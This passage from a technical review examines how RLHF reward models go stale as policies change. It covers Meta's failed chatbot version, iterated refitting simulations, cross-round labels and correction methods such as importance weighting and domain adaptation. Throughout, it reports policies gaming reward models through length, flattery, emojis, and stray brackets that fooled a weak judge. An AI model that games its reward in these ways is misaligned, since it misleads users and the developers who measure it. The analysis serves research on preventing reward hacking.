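| Llama 2: accuracy by strength of preference | How close annotators thought the pair was | Batch, prompts, generator |
| Social chatbots: along a row of the matrix | Reward model | Test pairs, labels, prompts, generator |
| Social chatbots: down a column | Test pairs and labels | Everything new in the added batch |

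Reading down a column comes closest to the refitting test for coverage failures, with the previous month's batch as a rough control. To complete the test, Meta would have needed its current annotators to compare some of the old generator's responses to the new prompts, using the new questions. If those comparisons had raised accuracy as much as the November batch did, the change of generator would not have been the cause of the gain.

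### The failure of version 12

Meta tested each new version of the chatbot for a week on randomly chosen users, usually sending a tenth of traffic to the new version and a tenth to the old. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both breadth and depth. With version 12, breadth barely changed (up 0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. A change in the user base can't explain this, because both groups used the product in the same week.

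On user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which predicted a great success. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, version 12 scored only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the user and internal win rates, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the 65% limit and engagement improved again, but one failure is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

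It isn't clear what the gap between the two numbers measures. The main text implies that it compares win rates on two sets of prompts, but a figure caption describes separate reward models trained on internal and user traffic. The gap could reflect prompt shift if the prompts differed, but if the reward models differed, it is closer to the disagreement one would expect when models extrapolate from different data.

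The paper also hints at another cause. Meta had trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. After the "failure of the V12 experiment", it used these predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward. The predictions had obvious biases, because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and often gave none to a useful clarifying question. If version 12 trained directly on these predictions, its failure may resemble that of the GPT-4o update more than a coverage failure.

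Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta brought it down by changing its annotation guidelines and data. But version 11 had increased engagement depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone are an unlikely explanation. The reward model may not have been the main source of the emojis. When Nie and colleagues removed emojis from everything the reward model scored, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the policy copying the style of earlier turns.

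Smaller overestimates were common before version 12. In tests before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the last between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. As with Anthropic's overestimate, some of the gap may come from differences in the conversations, since the people chatted with the models while the reward model scored replies to fixed prompts.

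### How developers refresh rewards now

In some recent systems, AI judges make all the repeated comparisons during reinforcement learning, while people supply much of the initial preference data and some of the grading criteria. Other developers still depend mainly on people. Trained annotators provided the main reward signal for Meta's social chatbots through the versions released in April 2025, and AI judges measured only faults such as preachiness and needless refusals. These examples don't show how common each arrangement is.

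Human comparisons remain useful for correcting a known fault. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. They collected extra comparisons to correct this and added examples to two other stages of training. On a hard test set, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

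Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in 2025, compares its own responses in pairs, using written criteria, for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. Moonshot first trained it as a judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers.

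This provides fresh labels on the current policy's responses, but only for the checkable tasks. Moonshot expects better judgment on those tasks to carry over to the rest. A judge that gets better at spotting faulty proofs may also get better at spotting faulty arguments in essays, but checked proofs seem less likely to teach it that people have grown tired of a particular style of condolence letter. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a successor model, for which Moonshot again used language models as judges, with criteria such as helpfulness and close adherence to instructions.

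*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its scores. At regular intervals, a language model reads 32 randomly chosen responses from the previous training step and their scores. It describes any new ways the policy seems to be gaming the reward, and later responses that fit a description lose points. The sample will almost certainly include a fault that appears in one in five responses, but it has only about a 28% chance of including one that appears in one in a hundred. Because penalties can only lower scores, they don't help with good responses that the reward model underrates.

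*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains an AI agent together with a critic that gives it written advice. Revising an attempt with the critic's advice raised the reward more than trying again without it, and this advantage was larger late in training. That fits the idea that a critic should be updated as the agent changes, but the test compares the critic with having no critic, so it doesn't show whether a frozen critic would have done worse.

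A frozen critic can stay accurate during training, at least in mathematics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used one as the reward for 310 training steps and checked how often it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. In the healthy runs, this rate showed no significant trend, and the steepest decline amounted to about two percentage points over the run. The rate fell significantly only in a run whose answers had almost stopped reaching a conclusion, and the critic had never trained on text like that.

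Even then, accuracy fell by only about three points. In the same experiments, policies trained on the critic's exact scores at first outperformed a policy trained with full supervision, scoring 29.2% against 25.0% on a mathematics competition. They then got worse as they exploited a length bias. A reward model can therefore still rank most answers correctly while the policy learns to exploit the few features the model gets wrong.

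## Which old comparisons to keep and how to link them to new ones

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds in which the generator changed but the prompts and the judge stayed the same, a condition that no developer's records meet. Their results favour keeping every old comparison when refitting the reward model. But keeping them may not be enough if both responses in every pair come from the same round, because the labels may not show whether the new behaviour is better than the old.

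### Four simulated rounds

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on example answers before any preference training (the "supervised model" below). In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and a new proxy with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, the gold model and the proxy scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. The KL penalty hardly restrained the policy, since β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points.

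Wolf and colleagues varied three choices, using eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for fitting the reward model | The latest 1,000; all of them; 1,000 drawn equally from every round |
| Reward for training the policy | The latest reward model; the average or minimum score of all reward models so far; one model with their averaged weights |
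| Starting policy | The supervised model; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's policy and its own starting point |

Keeping all the comparisons and restarting from the supervised model worked best. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences under all three ways of choosing comparisons. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Gains slowed after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

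Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The mismatch was smallest when the policy's responses resembled those in the reward model's training data. It grew again as the policy moved further from that data, fastest in the first round. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, but the measure is loose, because a proxy that gave the right mix of scores to the wrong responses would show no mismatch.

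### More data or more varied data

By the fourth round, a developer who keeps everything has four times as many comparisons, and they come from four different generators. The two conditions limited to 1,000 comparisons help separate the benefit of having more comparisons from the benefit of drawing them from more generators.

Comparing the first round with the fourth round that used only the latest preference pairs shows the effect of changing which policy generates the responses. Both reward models learned from 1,000 pairs labelled by the same judge, and both policies started from the supervised model. The prompts were also the same, if the algorithm was run as written. Yet the first policy's gold reward collapsed at high KL divergence and the fourth's didn't. This is the clearest evidence so far that fresh labels on a later policy's responses can repair a reward model, because extra data,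 new prompts and better labellers can't explain the difference. However, the judge was simulated and the models were tiny.

Mixing generators added little when the number of comparisons was fixed. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds worked slightly better than using the latest 1,000, but the latest-only condition had just four seeds, so the difference may be noise. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample also made only a modest difference.

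Using all 4,000 comparisons instead of a sample of 1,000 helped more. Both sets come from the same four generators, so this gain is due to the amount of data. It may be unusually large, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues didn't test 4,000 comparisons from the supervised model alone, which would have shown the effect of adding data without changing the generator.

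A calculation shows why a sample is a compromise. Suppose 10% of the supervised model's responses show a bad habit, and the rate falls to 0.075% in every later policy. A second bad habit appears in 0.01% of responses until the fourth round, when the policy that writes the pairs shows it in 20%. The table gives the expected number of pairs in which exactly one response shows the habit.

| Comparisons used in round four | Total | Old habit | New habit |
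|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 1.5 | 320 |
| Equal sample from four rounds | 1,000 | 46 | 80 |
| All rounds | 4,000 | 185 | 321 |

The sample has enough pairs to teach the reward model about both habits, but it discards three-quarters of the evidence about each. Keeping all the pairs takes more computation, but fitting a reward model usually costs little compared with paying people to label the pairs again.

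### The starting policy

The old habit matters most when policy training restarts from the supervised model. At the first step, the policy writes the same kinds of response as in round one, so a tenth of them show the habit. A reward model fitted to the latest 1,000 pairs has only one or two relevant labels, so training could bring the habit back. Later in the run, the policy writes the kinds of response covered in the second and third rounds. The reward model therefore has to score responses accurately throughout the run, and old comparisons supply much of the evidence it needs.

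Continuing from the last round's policy was the riskiest choice in the simulation, although it might avoid this problem because that policy has already lost the habit. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round, with the same rule for sampling comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so a better reward model helps little once the policy has almost stopped generating good ones.

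The blended starting policy averages the weights of the last policy with the weights that policy started from. It improved steadily on average, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. It did better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might eventually match restarting. Restarting also has a drawback, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round.

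### When to drop old comparisons

The gold model applied the same standard in every round, so old labels were as valid as new ones. In real projects, the standard may change between rounds. If the labelling instructions have changed, the developer should relabel the old pairs or drop them. Old labels are still correct if only the generator has changed.

Meta trained Llama 3's reward model for text on every batch of preference data, as noted earlier, but it was more selective when it trained the policy to work with images. For DPO, it kept only recent batches and dropped those that had become too off-policy, for example because the underlying pretrained model had changed. (A batch is off-policy if its responses come from a model unlike the one in training.)

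It makes sense to treat old comparisons differently for reward models and DPO. A reward model can learn what people prefer from any correctly labelled pair, regardless of who or what wrote the responses. DPO uses the pair to change the probabilities of those two responses, and Tang and colleagues found that a policy learned little from pairs it would almost never have written. Kim and colleagues also fit each policy to the newest batch alone in their analysis of DPO, but this shows that old batches are unnecessary under their assumptions, not that they do harm.

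Old comparisons can hurt when the reward model is too simple to fit old and new responses together. In the earlier example, medium answers are best and the reward model can use only length. If a developer pools equal numbers of pairs from the original model and the next policy, the two sets favour opposite lengths, so the best-fitting weight is only about 0.02 points per hundred words. With β at 0.2, the resulting policy writes medium answers 51% of the time. This is far better than using only the latest batch, but after two rounds it is just two percentage points above the 49% before any training. Ackermann and colleagues compromise between keeping and dropping old pairs by giving more weight to those that matter for the current policy.

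More rounds won't necessarily produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that would stay the same if it were refitted to the responses of a policy trained against it. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge quickly on such a model only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Policy training can violate that condition, because a small β turns small differences in score into large differences in odds.

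### Two rounds with nothing in common

Even a developer who keeps every comparison can be missing the one that matters. Suppose that in round one the policy writes only responses A and B, and that in round two it writes only C and D. Let n(A, B) be the number of times judges choose A over B, and so on. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of all the labels is

n(A, B) log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + n(B, A) log σ(r(B) − r(A)) + n(C, D) log σ(r(C) − r(D)) + n(D, C) log σ(r(D) − r(C))

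Adding any constant t to the scores of both C and D leaves the likelihood unchanged, because (r(C) + t) − (r(D) + t) = r(C) − r(D). If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 73% of the time, all three rows below fit the labels perfectly.

| t | A | B | C | D | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Old responses beat new ones |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A ties with C, and B with D |
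| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | New responses beat old ones |

A million more labels on the same two pairs would not narrow down t, which largely determines whether a policy trained on these scores produces old responses or new ones.

In real data almost every response is unique, so nearly every pair is as isolated as these two, even within a single round. The reward model has to connect pairs through features that responses share. This usually works because successive policies overlap. If 95% of the new policy's responses end with an offer of further help, about 95 of every 1,000 pairs contrast an answer that has the offer with one that doesn't. This becomes difficult when a behaviour goes from almost never occurring to almost always occurring between rounds. Suppose the old policy never made the offer and the new one always does. Then 88,000 labelled comparisons, 44,000 from each round, provide no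 evidence about the offer.

The reward model will still score the offer, and its inductive bias (its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) determines the score. If the model tends to ignore features that never helped it predict a label, the offer will score about zero. But the offer also makes an answer longer. If the old pairs taught the model that a hundred extra words are worth half a point, a twenty-word offer will gain 0.1 points. With β at 0.1, that gain multiplies the offer's odds by about 2.7, although nobody has compared an answer with the offer to one without it.

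Combining separate reward models doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If each model was trained on only one round, none was trained on labels comparing old responses with new ones. Taking the minimum score also requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Wolf and colleagues found that with smaller proxies, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With larger proxies, by the fourth round, taking the average or minimum score did nearly as well as keeping all the data. Reward models can therefore often estimate the relative value of old and new responses well enough, at least when the policies overlap.

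### What a cross-round comparison adds

The solution is to ask judges to compare an old response with a new one. Suppose 100 judges compare A with C and 70 choose C. This adds

70 log σ(r(C) − r(A)) + 30 log σ(r(A) − r(C))

to the log-likelihood. The sum is highest when r(C) − r(A) = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, then C scores 1.85 and D scores 0.85. One compared pair has fixed t, and the model can now predict the other three matchups between old and new responses. It predicts, for example, that D beats B 70% of the time.

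A single label can in principle connect the rounds, but it can't measure the gap. If one judge chooses C and nobody chooses A, the likelihood keeps rising as t grows, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores. With m labels and a true preference rate of p, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1/√(m · p(1 − p)). For 100 labels and a rate of 70%, the standard error is 0.22 points.

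These errors build up if each round is linked only to the one before. Ten rounds have nine links, so if each link has an independent error of 0.22 points, the error between the first and last rounds is about 0.65 points. Comparing every round with the original model's responses avoids this chain, but these comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. When judges choose the new response 98% of the time, 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.7 points. Using both kinds of link seems sensible, with most of the labels going to recent rounds.

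Cross-round pairs don't show which change the judges liked. A new answer may differ from an old one in tone, length and closing offer, and a single label covers all these differences. If the changes always occur together, the reward model can't separate their effects, just as it couldn't separate correct answers from boxed ones. To isolate the effect of the offer, researchers can delete it from some of the new answers and have judges compare each original with its shortened version.

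Some developers already collect pairs that could link rounds. For Llama 3, Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from different models, but both models may have come from the same round, in which case the pairs wouldn't link rounds. Xie and colleagues' exploration method pairs the current policy's response with one from the reference model, so every comparison is between a newer model and an older one.

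Wolf and colleagues' algorithm draws both responses in a pair from the same policy. They argue that sampling from earlier policies again is unnecessary because it amounts to reusing the old preference data at a higher cost. That is right if both responses come from the same old policy, but the existing data contains no pairs that mix an old response with a new one. The simulation worked well without mixed pairs, so they aren't always essential, but it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

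### Before-and-after pairs without a judge

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on cross-round pairs without human labels. They update a policy with DPO, then have the old and new versions answer the same prompts. Because the update is meant to improve the policy, they mark the newer response as preferred and refit the reward model on these pairs. They discard a pair if the previous reward model scored the newer response below the older one by at least one standard deviation of the older responses' scores.

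Using Llama 3 8B Instruct and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Shi and colleagues raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 23.1% to 54.1% in two policy updates. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. Part of the difference comes from a separate step that chose the best saved version of the policy, but the reward model seems to have improved too. When they used the updated reward model to train Mistral 7B, the win rate was 46.8%, compared with 42.0% for the original reward model. This makes it unlikely that the reward model had learned only to recognise the new Llama policy's style.

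Shi and colleagues' results also support keeping older data. The best reward model learned from both before-and-after pairs and ordinary pairs from earlier policies, labelled by the original reward model. With only the ordinary pairs, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell by 6.3 points. With only the before-and-after pairs, the policy declined less, but the reward model got slightly worse. They suggest that the ordinary pairs keep the reward model from losing what it had already learned.

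The weakness is that assuming newer responses are better fixes the sign of t before anyone has looked at them. Because almost every label favours the newer response, the loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it does with a single label. If the policy has learned to flatter users because the old reward model scores flattery too highly, these labels will teach the next reward model to favour flattery too. The filter won't catch this because it relies on the old reward model's scores.

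Shi and colleagues trained a policy for four rounds. In the fourth, the reward model still preferred the new responses to those from the previous round 57.7% of the time, even though the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had fallen from 44.9% to 40.3%. Their rule to stop when the reward model's preference dropped below 60% caught this decline, but they had chosen that threshold after seeing 63.5% in the first round. A policy that exploited the reward model more effectively would have stayed above the threshold.

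Human labels would remove the need for the assumption, and developers often collect them anyway when they test a new version against the last. In the tests before the launch of Meta's social chatbots, judges preferred each new version at most 52.5% of the time, so labelling the newer response as the winner would have been wrong nearly half the time. Training on the judges' actual choices would have linked the versions correctly, with a gap of 0.1 points or less, but the developer would then have needed other comparisons for testing.

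### Models that read both responses

A different proposal is to replace the score with a preference model, which reads two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) claim that such a model depends much less than a reward model on which policy generated its training data. They expect this to matter most over repeated rounds. In their view, a reward model needs "complete relearning" when the policy changes, while a preference model can build on what it has learned.

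Their argument assumes unlimited data. For any pair in the data, however common or rare, the best-fitting preference model outputs the true share of people who prefer the first response. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, by contrast, must match each response's average win rate against the generator's responses, and a different generator can change this average.

Munos and colleagues are right about the circular preferences described earlier, because a preference model can represent all three, whereas the best-fitting scores change with the generator.

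But they make this argument for what they call the "ideal case of perfect representations", in which the model can reproduce every true preference. Most of the contrast disappears if the same is assumed of a reward model, because the true reward then fits best whatever the generator, as explained earlier. Their theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the generator when Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce people's preferences. A preference model's advantage therefore comes from representing preferences that Bradley-Terry scores can't, and its size depends on how often people have such preferences.

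The guarantee also covers only pairs that could appear in the data. If round one compares A with B and round two compares C with D, a preference model can give any probability that C beats A and still fit every label. Suppose there are ten old responses and ten new ones. Once a reward model has learned the gaps within each round, it needs only one well-measured comparison between an old response and a new one to predict all 100 cross-round matchups. A preference model with no shared reward scale would need evidence about each matchup, although a real network would generalize from some to others. The reward model's predictions are only as good as the Bradley-Terry assumption, but when cross-round labels are scarce, a roughly correct assumption may help more than the preference model's flexibility.

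Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model can still depend on where its data came from when the data is limited or the network is imperfect. A preference model would have the same nine useful comparisons as a reward model for the behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses. The demand for "complete relearning" also seems too strong, since old comparisons kept helping the reward models in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. The main experiment on Nash learning, which trained models to summarize text, doesn't settle the question because it compares finished policies. Munos and colleagues also caution that a fair comparison with ordinary RLHF is difficult because the two methods rely on different learned models.

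Their training method also depends on comparisons between old and new behaviour. At each step, the preference model compares a response from the current policy with one from a second policy. In the most successful version, the second policy is a mixture of the current and initial policies. If training has made a response's odds 10,000 times higher than at the start, a mixture with a quarter of its weight on the initial policy makes them 1,000 times higher. As the policy moves away from its starting point, more of these comparisons are between new and older behaviour, and a preference model trained only on pairs from the same round may have had no labelled examples of such comparisons.

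## Correcting a reward model without fresh labels

Several methods are meant to correct a reward model after the policy has changed, without new judgments. Some reweight the old comparisons. Others add the policy's latest responses, which no one has judged. Either kind of correction can be right about a new behaviour only if the old labels contain evidence about it, or if some assumption correctly links it to behaviours that judges have compared.

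### Importance weighting

Importance weighting adds no information. It makes each old pair count in proportion to how much more often the current policy would write it. With μ for the old generator and π for the current policy, the weight of a pair is

w = [π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)]

The chance that a judge prefers y_w to y_l is the same whichever model wrote them, so it cancels from the weight w. Averaging w times the loss over the old generator's pairs therefore has the same expected value as averaging the unweighted loss over the current policy's pairs. With unlimited data, the weighted fit reaches the lowest loss the reward model can achieve on the current policy's responses, while the unweighted fit generally does not.

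Weighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to fit every old pair, as in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers. In that example, only about 430 of the 44,000 old comparisons are between a medium answer and a long one. If the policy now writes mainly medium and long answers, weighting makes those comparisons dominate the fit.

With finite data, the guarantee depends heavily on the largest weight, W. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

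4W·R + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. A pair in which both responses show the behaviour that goes from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 5 has a weight of 2,000², or 4 million. With 44,000 comparisons and δ at 0.05, the second term alone is about 52,000 times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

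### How much the old labels are worth

Effective sample size gives a more useful measure of the damage. Suppose that every label has independent noise with the same variance, s². A weighted average of the labels has variance s²·Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m labels has variance s²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)²/Σw²

So m is the number of unweighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate. Because density ratios average 1 over the old generator's responses, m is about n divided by the average of w² under the old generator, where n is the number of responses. This average of w² equals the average of w under the new policy.

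In the example, responses that show the behaviour have a ratio of 2,000 and all others have a ratio of about 0.8. The average ratio under the new policy is 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 0.8, or about 400.6. The 44,000 comparisons contain 88,000 responses, and dividing that by the average ratio gives about 220.

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, and a pair's weight w is the product of two independent ratios, one for each response. The average squared ratio for a single response is 400.6, so the average of w² is 400.6², or about 160,500. The effective sample size of the 44,000 comparisons is therefore 44,000/160,500, or about 0.27 comparisons.

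No actual sample can count as less than one observation under this formula. The figure of 0.27 is lower because it includes pairs that the dataset almost certainly doesn't contain. Both responses show the behaviour in 4% of the new policy's pairs, but the old generator would produce such a pair only once in 100 million. A developer who put the weights of the 44,000 existing pairs into the formula would get about 79, which is higher only because the missing pairs are left out of the sum. About a third of the total weight would also come from the nine pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour.

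Weighting works better when the old generator produced the behaviour more often. In the example with three answer lengths, the first round of training raises the share of long answers from 1% to 63%, and after weighting, the 44,000 comparisons are still as informative as nearly 30 unweighted ones.

Real policies tend to leave far fewer effective pairs than either example. The average density ratio is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so the effective number of pairs is at most n·exp(−2·KL). At a KL divergence of 20 nats, well within the range that Ackermann and colleagues plot, their 278,496 comparisons would be equivalent to at most about a trillionth of one comparison.

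### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore shrank the weights drastically, replacing w with

(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9. In the running example, each of the nine useful comparisons would count about 0.3% more than an ordinary one. Ackermann and colleagues say that the exponent of 0.001 approximates a per-token average of the density ratios for responses of 106 tokens, but a per-token average would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009.

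Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, works in stages.

1. A supervised model writes pairs of responses, a gold model with 8 billion parameters labels them, and the developer fits a reward model.
2. The policy trains against it for 100,000 responses.
3. The developer computes new weights for the old pairs and refits the reward model to the same labels.
4. The KL penalty's reference becomes the current policy. The developer also resets the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward. Training then continues for another 100,000 responses.

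The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset, with the gold model as judge.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
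| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row is an average, taken over three runs. The ordinary result for Pythia 2.8B seems unusually weak, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a Pythia 1B run, the whole procedure took about 19% longer than ordinary PPO.

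### What produced the gain

The method makes several changes at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested them separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each, and most of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
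| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are less certain, because results for this model varied by 2 to 3 points between runs in the main experiment. They also can't all be attributed to importance weighting. A second reward model fitted to the same labels will probably make somewhat different mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and this alone could stop a policy from exploiting the first model's mistakes. The experiment lacked a control refit with equal weights. The refit used an exponent of 0.001, which already made its weights nearly equal.

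In two-stage runs without the 0.9/0.1 mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all above PPO's 64.4%. If weighting caused the improvement over PPO, stronger weights should change the win rate in some consistent way, but there is no visible trend.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues strengthen the case for the KL reference. They trained policies with GRPO and periodically moved the reference to the current policy, but never refitted the reward model. The win rate on summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B. It rose by 16 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B but didn't rise for the 1.5B version. On AlpacaFarm's chat instructions, a moving reference was about as good as a fixed one for two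 models and worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

As with REBEL, repeatedly moving the reference weakens the penalty in theory, but just using a weaker penalty didn't match the results in either paper. The 2026 paper offers a different explanation. Each time the reference moves, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles into a region where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward. The researchers used the gold model to label pairs from the current policy, and found that the reward model's loss on these pairs fell in the same period. The reward model hadn't changed, so the loss fell because the policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

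They then produced this effect directly by penalising the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. On AlpacaFarm, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2%. In another test, a weak language model judged answers to grade-school maths problems. Without any penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

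The gradient penalty relies on the assumption that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably a mistake. This suits errors such as stray brackets, but many errors produce no sharp peak. For example, a reward model that has learned "longer is better" scores a 300-word answer only slightly above a 290-word one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could even favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. The assumption also fails when a small change greatly affects quality, such as when one character breaks a program.

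### Making old and new responses look alike

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled responses to change how the reward model represents text. DIAL, the method introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), uses labelled pairs from one domain and unlabelled text from another. It attaches two outputs to a language model.

1. A critic learns to give high scores to the internal representations of old-domain text and low scores to those of new-domain text.
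2. The language model learns representations that make the critic's task as hard as possible.
3. A reward output learns from the labelled pairs as usual, using the same representations.

The gap between the critic's average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

error on new text ≤ error on old text + (K/2) × distance

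where K limits how fast the reward can change. The theorem measures the distance between the texts themselves, however, which training can't alter. DIAL reduces the distance between their representations, and a small distance there doesn't guarantee that people's preferences line up too.

For example, suppose half of the old answers cite a source, and judges prefer those. The new answers never cite anything, but half of them flatter the user. The critic can't distinguish the two sets if the representations of flattering answers coincide with those of either cited or uncited answers. The distance is zero in both cases, but the reward model scores flattering answers higher in the first case and lower in the second. Without labels, the outcome depends on which similarities the language model already represents.

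Another problem arises when a behaviour goes from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 5, because the critic can then easily use it to tell new responses from old ones. The language model can prevent this by erasing the feature that marks the behaviour, which leaves the reward model unable to reward or penalise it. This might stop a policy from exploiting an overrated behaviour, but it would also discard the little information the labels provided about it.

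Wu and Choudhury got their best results with DIAL where the old preferences carried over by construction. They trained on English answers from Reddit and tested on machine translations of similar answers, keeping the original labels. Accuracy on legal questions in Korean rose from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% reached with Korean labels. Average accuracy across languages rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The hardest transfer was from short fragments of argument to long student essays. There, DIAL raised the rank correlation with true ratings from 0.51 to 0.56, closing about a seventh of the gap to the 0.86 reached by a reward model trained on labelled essays. Two simpler methods did about as well on this transfer. None of the experiments tested a policy that had changed between rounds.

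### Spreading out the scores

Dou, Liu and colleagues (*MetaRM*, 2024) noticed that as PPO continues, the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt move closer together. They interpreted this as the model becoming less able to tell responses apart, and tried to restore that ability with meta-learning, which here means choosing updates by their effect after a trial step.

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt. The spread J is the average of σ(|r(y₁) − r(y₂)|) over pairs of these responses.
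2. The reward model takes a trial step that increases J.
3. From this trial position, the developer computes the ordinary loss on a batch of old comparisons.
4. The gradient of that loss updates the reward model's original parameters.

To a first approximation, this favours reward models for which separating the new responses also improves the fit to the old labels. Because J uses an absolute value, reversing the sign of every score leaves it unchanged. All the evidence about which answer is better therefore comes from the old pairs, not the new responses.

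The method assumes that responses with similar scores differ in quality, and that the differences that mattered in old pairs matter in new ones. But scores may also converge because the policy's outputs have become more alike. Separating the scores of two equally good responses can only add error. If two responses differ in a way no old pair did, the old labels can't determine which should score higher.

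In Dou and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, human judges compared each round's policy with the supervised model on 100 prompts per task.

| Round | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins | Summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 69% |

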